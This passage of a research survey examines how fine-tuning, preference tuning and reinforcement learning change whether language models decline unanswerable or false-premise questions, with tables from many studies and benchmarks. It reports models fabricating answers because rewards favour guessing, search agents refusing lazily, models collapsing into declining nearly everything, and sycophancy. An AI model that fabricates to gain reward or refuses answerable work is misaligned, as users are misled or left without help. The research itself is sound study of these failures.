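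The same drawback appears in differently trained models on a different task. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models that can use retrieved documents as well as their own knowledge. After fine-tuning for abstention, the 3-billion-parameter Trust-Align model correctly declined 89% of unanswerable questions, up from 36%, but it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. Its accuracy on the answerable questions it attempted was 52%, compared with 50% for the original model. If it had mainly declined the answerable questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the rest should have risen more.

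*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that models lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct answers when they learned to refuse harmful requests before learning to refuse questions whose answers they did not know. Training in the reverse order largely avoided these losses. This supports Itai and colleagues' finding that different kinds of refusal affect one another inside a model.

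### Invented concepts, people and events

Zhang and colleagues also tested their models on questions about made-up concepts. The table shows how often each model refused to answer. In the prompts for the base models and the ordinarily fine-tuned ones, the researchers explicitly told the models that they could refuse.

| Model | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 7.31% | 0.96% | 95.72% |
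| LLaMA-7B | 2.02% | 20.55% | 99.18% |
| LLaMA-13B | 4.76% | 2.36% | 98.17% |

These are very large improvements, but the test contained no matching questions about real concepts, so it can't rule out general caution.

In *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection*, Piché, Milios and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B for short biographies and accounts of historical events. They sorted the real subjects into three groups by the length of their Wikipedia pages. For each task, they added a fourth group of 30 invented subjects, all of which the model should decline to write about. GPT-4 made up the names, and the researchers checked some of them with a web search.

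They made the training data by having each model write many versions of a response and then judge how likely each claim was to be true, based on how well it agreed with the other versions. A true claim scored 1, a false claim cost λ, and a refusal scored 0. The penalty depended on ρ, the lowest accuracy at which answering should be worthwhile:

λ = ρ / (1 − ρ)

At a target of 50%, λ is 1. A biography expected to contain six true claims and eight false ones scores −2, so the model is trained to imitate the refusal instead. At a target of 80%, λ is 4, and even a biography with ten true claims and three false ones scores −2. The researchers used the 50% target for their main results.

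Without this training, the models almost never declined to answer questions about the invented subjects, even when the prompt told them to abstain if unsure. The exception was Llama 2, which, given that instruction, often declined to answer about invented people but not about invented events. Piché and colleagues suggest that its developers had taken more care over information about people than about events.

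The fine-tuned models usually declined both, although none of their training examples concerned an invented subject. For invented events, however, only the Llama 2 models trained to imitate the best response always declined. Those trained on the same material by preference tuning or reinforcement learning seldom declined, and may have learned to give vaguer answers instead.

This is better evidence of recognition than the R-Tuning table, because the models had to generalize from obscure subjects to invented ones. But they also declined far more often. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama 2 declined 73% of the requests for biographies of real people, up from 1%. Many of those people were very obscure, so many of the refusals may have been justified. The exact rates for invented subjects are uncertain because each task included only 30 of them.

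### Recognition or a habit of phrasing

The diffusion model LLaDA2.0-mini accepted about half as many invented names as Ling-mini-2.0. Most of its refusals used one of two stock phrases, while Ling's varied. LLaDA started from Ling's parameters, so the two models probably share much of their knowledge, and differences in later training could explain the gap. That training may have taught LLaDA to recognise unfamiliar names, or only to answer a certain kind of question with a stock phrase.

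If LLaDA had a general habit of declining, it should also decline questions about real things. But *Lost in Diffusion* reports that it declined only 5.86% of questions about facts in Wikipedia, hardly more than Ling's 4.82%. This is evidence against a general habit, but LLaDA may still tend to decline questions that take a certain form. The Wikipedia questions asked for particular facts, while the invented names appeared in requests such as "Can you describe the medicine arocef linctus?" A fairer test would use the same wording to ask about real but obscure medicines.

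Another diffusion model in the study, Dream-7B-Instruct, accepted 47.95% of the invented names, compared with 79.55% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a closely related standard model. But like the Gemma 2 models in HalluLens, Dream often declined because it would not provide information on medications.

*Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes a method that starts every refusal in the training data with one special marker and every other response with another. The model learns to associate each marker with the kind of reply that follows, so the developer can later make refusals more or less common by adjusting how likely the model is to produce the refusal marker. This changes how often the model declines without adding to its knowledge.

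The habit of abstaining can also depend on an instruction in the prompt. In an experiment in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to answer "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When the researchers removed this instruction from all the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

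New subjects are a harder test of recognition, because a model can't rely on the kinds of question it saw in training. Zhang and colleagues called declining a "meta-skill" because models trained on several tasks also did better on a task they had not seen. Results were less consistent when they trained models on a single task and tested them on new subjects. They scored how well each model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. R-Tuning raised the largest model's score from 64 to 77 on one dataset, but lowered the middle-sized model's from 78 to 75.

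Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA and also tested it on Natural Questions, a different dataset. The table gives correct and wrong answers as percentages of all questions. The model declined to answer the rest.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA, correct | TriviaQA, wrong | Natural Questions, correct | Natural Questions, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.8 | 33.2 | 40.3 | 59.7 |
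| Original, told to admit ignorance | 53.9 | 20.8 | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.0 | 38.1 | 21.0 | 48.5 |
| Refusal-aware fine-tuning | 45.4 | 13.2 | 17.2 | 25.6 |

If refusal-aware training teaches a model to recognise what it doesn't know, it should remove a larger share of the model's wrong answers than of its right ones. On TriviaQA, the training removed 60% of the original model's wrong answers and 32% of its right ones. On Natural Questions, it removed 57% of each, as would be expected if the model refused at random.

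Refusals were probably not the only reason for the loss of correct answers on Natural Questions, since ordinary fine-tuning had also nearly halved their number. Compared with the ordinarily fine-tuned model, the refusal-aware one gave 47% fewer wrong answers and 18% fewer right ones. Some ability to recognise ignorance therefore seems to have carried over to the new questions, but the damage from fine-tuning cancelled out the benefit. By Zhu and colleagues' combined measure, telling the original model to admit ignorance worked better on Natural Questions. Llama 2 fared better after the change, with 61% fewer wrong answers and 45% fewer right ones.

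*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the clearest sign that models can recognise a problem before they learn to act on it. Li and Gu trained Qwen3 reasoning models on a single question about the cost of a payphone call, with the initial rate left out. The models often noted in their written reasoning that the rate was missing, then assumed one and gave a price anyway.

Li and Gu used *self-distillation*, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has different instructions. The copy was told to abstain if the question was unanswerable, and the model, given no instruction, learned to assign similar probabilities to each next token. The training question was about a payphone and omitted the rate. After ten updates, the 4-billion-parameter model handled 86% of unanswerable test questions correctly, up from 47%, and the improvement extended to history and graduate-level science. Its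 accuracy on answerable questions fell from 91% to 87%. Training on the same payphone question with the rate included produced no improvement.

Ten updates on one question are very unlikely to have taught the model to spot missing information in history and science. More likely, the model could already spot it and learned to stop when it did. But a reader can see from the question itself that a phone rate is missing, whereas a question about an invented chemist may look normal. To decline the question about the chemist, the model has to notice that it remembers nothing about the name, and Li and Gu did not test whether their training helps with that.

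## What preference tuning and reinforcement learning contribute

In preference tuning, a model usually learns from its own replies instead of copying someone else's, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. So whether a model learns to decline a question about an invented chemist depends on whether "I don't know" scores higher than a confident biography.

In the standard form of RLHF, people known as raters read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. It gives each reply a number, r, and a formula turns two such numbers into a prediction:

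P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The prediction is 50% if the numbers are equal and 88% if A's is higher by 2. The developers then train the language model to write replies that get high numbers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common shortcut, trains on the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

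Nothing in this procedure checks whether the chemist existed. A rater comparing a detailed biography with a refusal may well pick the biography, but should pick the refusal if they look up the name or if their instructions penalise invented facts.

### What raters and reward models favour

Most of the evidence concerns hedged answers, such as "I think it's Paris", rather than outright refusals. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined four sets of preference data behind an open reward model. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected replies and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, hedged replies won 9% less often than plain ones. Replies with emphatic expressions of certainty also did slightly worse than plain ones, so raters did not favour confident language as such.

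This bias is small, and it may not be a mistake, since hedged replies could be worse in other ways. The reward model trained on these data had a much larger bias. For replies about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, replies with expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedged replies −1.86. If the formula above applies, the gap between plain and hedged replies corresponds to a predicted preference for plain replies of more than 99%. That percentage won't hold in general, because the replies were very short and artificial, but the reward model had apparently amplified a weak tendency in the ratings.

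Plain wording also affects whether users rely on an answer. In the same paper, 25 people decided whether to rely on an assistant's answers to hard trivia questions or look them up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements of certainty. When the assistant hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark and the older model from the 2024 work. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of right and wrong answers. All five models scored wrong answers lower with this hedge than without it, although a hedged wrong answer should score higher. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell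 by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues then found the pattern of internal activity that separated hedged from direct answers, and removed it. Afterwards, each reward model tended to favour direct answers on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers where it had ranked them wrongly. The reward models therefore contained some information about their own reliability, which a general penalty on hedging had hidden.

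Raters could score refusals higher or lower than hedged answers, since a hedged answer still gives the user something and a refusal gives nothing. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct test in *TruthRL*, which reports how often models declined factual questions before and after RLHF. Averaged over four sets of questions, with no documents to consult, the share that Qwen2.5-7B declined barely changed, from 15.9% to 15.7%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 14.8% to 21.5%, but this was not an improvement, because wrong answers also rose and correct ones fell from 32.1% to 20.7%.

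They also tried RLKF, a variant of RLHF whose preference data favour a refusal when the model doesn't know the answer. Qwen then declined 44.4% of the questions and Llama 40.4%. Wrong answers fell by about 22 percentage points for Qwen and 18 for Llama, but correct answers also fell by 6 or 7 points. Preference tuning can therefore teach a model to abstain if the preference data favour abstention.

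### Ratings that may not be preferences

A reward model treats every choice as evidence of what the rater prefers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some ratings are nonattitudes, a term from Converse's work on unstable survey answers. They looked at two datasets in which the same person had rated identical or very similar material more than once. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and zero to a reworded version.

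In the first dataset, PRISM, a person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 of these pairs with identical material and classified 25 (57%) as nonattitudes because the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. They had selected these pairs for inconsistency, so the share among all ratings must be much lower.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. The more consistent half of the raters gave ratings about 13 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency did not average out, as it mostly would if it were only random noise. The researchers leave open whether dropping these raters would produce a better reward model.

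All of this concerns ratings of harm and values, so applying it to factual abstention is an inference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. But a rater who compares a biography of an unfamiliar chemist with a refusal is in much the same position as Bishop's respondents, because they cannot tell from memory whether the chemist existed but must choose anyway. If they choose at random, the reward model learns nothing about when to decline, and if they go by fluency or detail, it learns to reward fabrication. A "can't tell" button might reduce the problem, as don't-know filters do in surveys.

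### Abstention after each stage

Kirichenko and colleagues used AbstentionBench to compare the training stages of Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a version after each stage. Their main measure was *abstention recall*, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. The table gives averages across the benchmark, along with accuracy on answerable questions.

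| Stage | 8B: abstention recall | 8B: accuracy | 70B: abstention recall | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1) | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Preference tuning raised abstention recall by 10 points at both model sizes, whereas the bias against hedging would predict a drop. The final training stage, which rewarded correct maths and verifiable instruction-following, lowered recall by only one or two points.

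The gains may come partly from training on similar questions. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that Tülu's training data include examples from CoCoNot, one of the collections in the benchmark. Despite the average gains, the 8B model became worse at abstaining when questions lacked essential context, with a sharp drop during supervised fine-tuning.

Models trained to reason at length did much worse. A version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek trained on reasoning had a recall of 46%, compared with 66% for the original. Recall was 43% for s1.1, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5 32B, compared with 71% for the original. Recall fell by an average of 24 points, even though both reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of maths problems and worsened on another.

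The developers of both models used supervised fine-tuning on reasoning that other models had written. The 24-point fall is therefore evidence about imitating reasoning that nearly always ends in an answer, not about reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1, which did learn to reason through reinforcement learning, had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%, although the two models are not a matched pair.

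### When a guess costs nothing

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs no raters. A program compares the model's answer with a known one and typically gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" gets 0. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing somebody's birthday correctly. Its expected reward is 0.1 if it guesses and 0 if it declines, so it does better by guessing.

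A three-way reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this reward, a guess with a 10% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, so declining is better.

| Chance of being right | Expected reward for answering, 1 or 0 | Expected reward for answering, +1, 0 or −1 | Reward for declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −1 | 0 |
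| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

The top row applies when a model is asked for the birthday of someone who never existed. With the two-way reward, inventing a date and declining both earn nothing, so the reward doesn't directly encourage fabrication. It does so indirectly through questions about real people, where a guess sometimes earns a reward and declining never does. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that a model trained this way extends the habit of answering to questions it should decline.

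With the three-way reward, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%, the *correctness threshold*. A larger penalty for wrong answers raises this threshold, by the same formula Piché and colleagues used to set their penalty.

Wei and colleagues trained models with both kinds of reward. Like most recent methods, theirs uses *group-relative* training. The model writes several replies to each question, and training makes a reply more likely if it scores above the group's average. Suppose three replies are wrong and one is a refusal. With the two-way reward, all four score the same, so the model learns nothing from the question. With the three-way reward, the scores are −1, −1, −1 and 0, and the refusal becomes more likely. If two replies are right, one is wrong and one is a refusal, the average is 0.25, and the refusal becomes less likely.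 The three-way reward can therefore encourage refusals on hard questions and discourage them on easy ones.

The table shows the results without documents, as percentages of all questions.

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Wrong | Declined | Llama 3.1 8B: correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Two-way reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
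| Three-way reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

The two-way reward almost eliminated abstention. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half in both models, and about 60% of the answers they still gave were right. But it also lowered the share of correct answers by 10 percentage points for Qwen and about 6 for Llama, compared with the two-way reward.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward Llama received for declining. If that reward is a, answering has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2, so rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 set thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. On one question set, with documents available, the model declined 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the questions at these settings. Wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%. Correct answers hardly changed between the first two settings but fell by 6 percentage points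 at the third. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that the size of the abstention reward controls this trade-off, and that larger models lose less accuracy.

Abstention learned from this reward also carried over to a new subject better than abstention learned from refusal-aware fine-tuning. After training on general factual questions, a model fine-tuned with R-Tuning declined to answer 91.3% of a set of school maths problems, while the model trained with the three-way reward declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

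### Other ways to reward a refusal

Several groups have tried to improve on a fixed reward of 0 for declining. *TIAR* (2026) bases the reward on how often the model's other attempts at the same question succeed. Declining earns +1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. This suits questions about invented names, since no attempt to answer them can succeed, but the training data must include such questions.

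AI agents that search the web have an extra reason to decline, because writing a refusal is much easier than carrying out a long search. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "lazy refusal". Its method bases the reward for declining on the model's estimated ability to answer, then lowers that reward if the model refuses too often during training and raises it if the model refuses too rarely.

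*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Declining every question would maximize this reward, because a refusal always earns the highest possible score. Training therefore relies on a penalty for moving away from the original model to prevent this, and in the published experiments the penalty worked. Qwen3-8B's accuracy over all questions fell by less than 15% in relative terms, while its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on PopQA, a set of factual questions, some about obscure things.

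In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) wanted a model that also explains why it can't answer. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4,600 examples, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture of problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. Apart from a bonus for correct formatting, the rewards were as follows.

| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
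|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong or unsupported answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without it | −1 | 0.3 |

The model declined 68.1% of the unanswerable test questions, up from 9.4%, and gave the right explanation for 55.1%, up from 0.6%. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, and false claims of ignorance rose slightly, from 18.8% to 20.4%.

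Not all of this gain required reinforcement learning. The original model declined 59.2% of the unanswerable questions when its prompt included five worked examples, so its 9.4% rate was probably low partly because the prompt did not show what kind of reply was expected. Fine-tuning alone reached 51.9%. On two collections not used in training, the full method raised refusals by about 10 percentage points, far less than on the researchers' own test.

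The training questions and the penalties strongly affected the results. When trained without unanswerable questions, the model declined only 4.4% of those in the test, but its accuracy on answerable ones reached 67.5%, which suggests that learning to abstain lowered that accuracy by about 10 percentage points. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for declining an answerable question, false claims of ignorance rose to 36.2%.

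Under that penalty, a model that does not know when a real but obscure chemist was born scores 0 for a wrong guess and −1 for an honest "I don't know". If the model has no chance of guessing correctly but can always explain a refusal properly, declining has the higher expected reward only when the question is more likely than not to be unanswerable. The reward therefore trains a model to spot defective questions but discourages it from admitting ordinary ignorance. To benefit from the reward when asked about an invented chemist, the model would have to distinguish that chemist from an obscure real one, which Jung and Gonen's results suggest is hard.

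### Collapse into silence

A reward that makes selective answering the best policy does not guarantee that training will find it. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on the easy 30% of its training questions and a 10% chance on the rest. With the three-way reward, answering everything earns an average of 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.29, answering only the easy questions earns +0.27, and declining everything earns 0. A model that starts by answering everything could therefore raise its reward by declining everything, without learning to answer selectively.

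Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, showed that a model can slide into declining everything and get stuck there. In the simplest version of their analysis, the push that training gives to a model's tendency to answer a question is:

push = s(1 − s) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

Here s is the probability of answering, m is the expected gain from answering instead of declining, v is the model's internal score for answering, v₀ is the starting value of v, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. As s approaches zero, so does s(1 − s), which weakens the effect of the reward and also that of the penalty, which developers rely on to pull the model back towards its original behaviour.

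If every question had its own v, the model would keep answering the easy questions, because m is positive for them. But a model shares parameters across questions, so losses on hard questions can make it decline easy ones. As this happens, the average reward rises from −0.29 towards 0, so a developer watching only that number would see steady improvement.

Che and colleagues reproduced this in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 500 questions from the easier part of the mixture, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training updates. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94% to 97% of these questions right, so it had not lost the facts. The collapse did not happen when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates, answered almost no questions for about 6,000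 more updates, and then began to answer again.

Group-relative training can also change the threshold. Many versions divide each reply's distance from the group's average score by the spread of the group's scores. Suppose seven of eight replies are refusals and one is a wrong answer. The wrong answer ends up 2.65 standard deviations below average whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the spread grows in proportion to the penalty. A penalty of 9 should produce a threshold of 90%, but when answers are this rare, the size of the penalty has no effect, and the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

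Wei and colleagues saw no collapse with the three-way reward. Che and colleagues suggest that answering everything may still have been rewarded on average in that training data, and they built their own mixtures so that it would not be. Their models declined by choosing one designated word at the start of the reply. They did not test refusals in free prose, so it is unclear how often ordinary training would collapse in this way.

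To address this, the researchers remove the option to decline from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and training rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence. The developer then sets a confidence threshold below which the system withholds the answer. With this method, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of the easier questions with 94% accuracy, although the researchers took its confidence from its internal activity rather than its words.

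### Whether RLHF reduces abstention

RLHF reduced abstention in some older models, but it does not always do so. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, and that the versions trained with RLHF did the reverse. However, preference tuning raised abstention in Tülu 3, ordinary RLHF had little effect on Qwen in Wei and colleagues' tests, and RLKF raised abstention sharply.

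The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that reinforcement learning reduces abstention when only correct answers earn a reward and all the training questions have answers. Under those conditions, abstention almost disappeared in two models and fell to 4.4% in *Abstain-R1*. The size of the effect varies, however, as the last stage of Tülu's training reduced abstention by only a point or two.

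Research on sycophancy, a related fault often attributed to preference tuning, also suggests that it is a mistake to blame one training stage. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) measured how readily models give in to a user's opinion or pushback, using 741 saved versions from 30 lines of models. In most lines, the tendency was present before any training as an assistant. Later training increased it in some cases and reduced it in others, with opposite effects on two models built from the same OLMo base.

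There is much less evidence on questions about invented things than on unanswerable questions in general. In a small test by Piché and colleagues, neither preference tuning nor reinforcement learning reliably taught Llama 2 to decline questions about invented events. The result suggests one difficulty with penalising false claims, which is that a model can avoid the penalty either by declining to answer or by making fewer claims that can be checked.

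## How question wording and stated penalties change abstention

The same trained model can decline a question in one wording and answer it in another. The question "Should the Public Affairs Act be repealed?" *presupposes*, as linguists put it, that the act exists, and so do both obvious answers, yes and no. To reject that presupposition, a person or a model has to object to the question itself. "Does the Public Affairs Act exist?" has no such presupposition, and models do better on questions like it.

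### Questions with a false premise

In an early test of false premises, *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked three models, all long since replaced, about American case law. Some questions asked about a real judge's dissent in a real case, although the judge had not written one. Others asked in what year the Supreme Court had overruled decisions that it has never overruled. The table shows how often each model accepted the false premise, excluding abstentions.

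| False premise | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dissent in a Supreme Court case | 39% | 100% | 0% |
| A dissent in an appeals court case | 78% | 100% | 2% |
| The overruling of a Supreme Court case | 82% | 100% | 3% |

Llama 2's seemingly excellent results include many replies that rejected the premise by saying that a real case or judge did not exist. Dahl and colleagues counted these replies as successes. When they asked directly whether real Supreme Court cases existed, Llama 2 answered incorrectly for 30% of them, and for all of them when the prompt included a few worked examples.

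Questions of the same type with true premises can expose this habit. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a set of geography questions, shows that they need to match the false-premise questions closely. Without access to documents, every model refused answerable questions built from the same templates as the false-premise ones more often than answerable questions in general, by 7 to 48 percentage points. A comparison with the general rate would therefore have overstated how well the models spotted false premises.

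*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on the user's device. The model made up an answer to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about a property of something nonexistent, and declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones. The rate of made-up answers was 43 to 62 percentage points lower for similar small models from the Gemma, Llama and Ministral families.

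Asking a model directly whether a question's premise is sound may not help much when the premise is a false belief about something real. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used questions that people had posted on Reddit, half of which rested on a mistaken assumption. When the researchers asked five models whether each question's premise was sound, four distinguished sound questions from unsound ones only somewhat better than chance (scoring 0.64 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance). The fifth did worse than chance because it called nearly every question sound. A model that relies on unfamiliar names to detect false premises would find none in, for instance, a question about why people use only a tenth of their brains.

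*MultiHoax* (2025) reports that newer models easily handle the simple false premises that caught earlier ones, so it hides the false assumption in a chain of facts. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that models also struggled with false premises in questions about images, but improved with training. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that when a model checks premises badly, its answers to ordinary questions get worse.

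### Nonsense in real terminology

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench contains 100 nonsensical questions that use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three models grade each reply as a clear challenge, a partial challenge or an acceptance of the nonsense. Arena, a site that ranks models, lists results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The share of clear challenges ranged from 2% to 91%, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring highest. The best OpenAI and Google models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, each scored 48%. In a later entry in the benchmark's repository, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, the chat version of GPT-5.5 scored 34%. All three companies have since released newer models.

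The change at Anthropic was recent. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025 every vendor's models accepted nonsense at least half the time. More reasoning did not reliably raise scores, and it lowered them in several model families. Arena suggests that training on reasoning teaches a model to solve whatever problem it is given. That would fit the low abstention Kirichenko and colleagues found in reasoning models, but nobody has tested the explanation on this benchmark.

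The scores also depend on what counts as a challenge. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique on a personal site, points out that a model gets zero if it treats the nonsensical phrase as a metaphor and answers. Such a model may have noticed the problem and chosen a charitable reading. The critique argues that the grading therefore favours Claude's style of reply, whoever the judges are. The benchmark also has no sound questions, so a model that challenged everything would get full marks. Differences in style can't explain all of the gap between 2% and 91%, but they could explain most of a gap of a few points.

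### Stating the score in the question

A false premise pushes a model towards answering, but stating the penalty for a wrong answer can push it towards declining. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in every test question, and they call such questions *open rubric*. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and declining earns t, a number between 0 and 1 that the question states. If p is the model's chance of being right, answering earns p on average, so the model should answer only when p is greater than t.

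A test can offer the same incentive with the kind of penalty that Piché and colleagues used in training. A correct answer then earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L:

L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, L is 0.75/0.25, or 3. Under the first version, a model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.60 on average by answering and 0.75 by declining. Under the second, it scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering and 0 by declining, so it should decline in both cases. With a 90% chance, answering scores 0.90 against 0.75 in the first version and 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 against 0 in the second, so it should answer. The two versions agree at every value of p because subtracting t from the first score and dividing by 1 − t gives the second. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) subtracts t without dividing, so at a threshold of 0.85 a correct answer scores 0.15 and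 a mistake scores −0.85.

Teachers have long used penalties like these in exams, and students know about them before they answer. Tests of language models have usually applied penalties only after the model has answered, when it can no longer adjust.

Kalai and colleagues tested stated scoring rules on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions and thresholds (t) of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. In all cases but one, the models declined more often as the threshold rose. The table gives their average scores at t = 0.5, where an error loses one point. The first column gives scores under the same penalty when the models had not been told about it.

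| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Stating the rule helped all four models, but they all had negative scores at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, where an error loses three and nine points respectively. A model that declined every question would have scored higher, with zero.

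An instruction never to abstain reversed the accuracy ranking of two other OpenAI models. Without a stated rule, o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the other 63.2%. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. Much of o4-mini's original lead therefore came from guessing more often rather than from greater knowledge.

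Kalai and colleagues want developers to have a reason to adopt methods that reduce fabrication. They tested one in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared about rankings would not use it. They also tested a version that always picks an answer when there is no penalty. This version raised every model's score at every threshold when the scoring rule was stated. They acknowledge that real users seldom state a threshold, so good results on these tests do not guarantee sensible caution in ordinary conversation.

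### One line against the threshold

A model that declines more often under such a rule may be following the threshold, or it may only be reacting to the mention of abstaining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish the two, using 12 *checkpoints*, or saved versions of a model. OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B were each tested after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning and as the final release. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, so they were about real things.

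Some prompts stated the rule in Kalai and colleagues' words. Others added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a threshold of t = 0.75, that line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

The table shows the rates for the four final releases and for two other models that Moon added.

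| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | Rule and line, t = 0.5 | Rule and line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% | 5% | 95% | 94% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12% | 8% | 92% | 94% |
| Phi-4 14B | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 23% | 24% | 39% | 39% |

OLMo 2 already declined 95% of questions, so it had little room to decline more. Phi-4 and Granite had plenty of room, but their abstention rates also barely changed.

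Other wording changes had a larger effect than the threshold. The next table gives average rates for the 12 checkpoints. Where a prompt states a threshold, it is t = 0.75.

| Wording | Abstention |
|---|---|
| No rule | 4% |
| The rule, with a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure", otherwise abstain | 10% |
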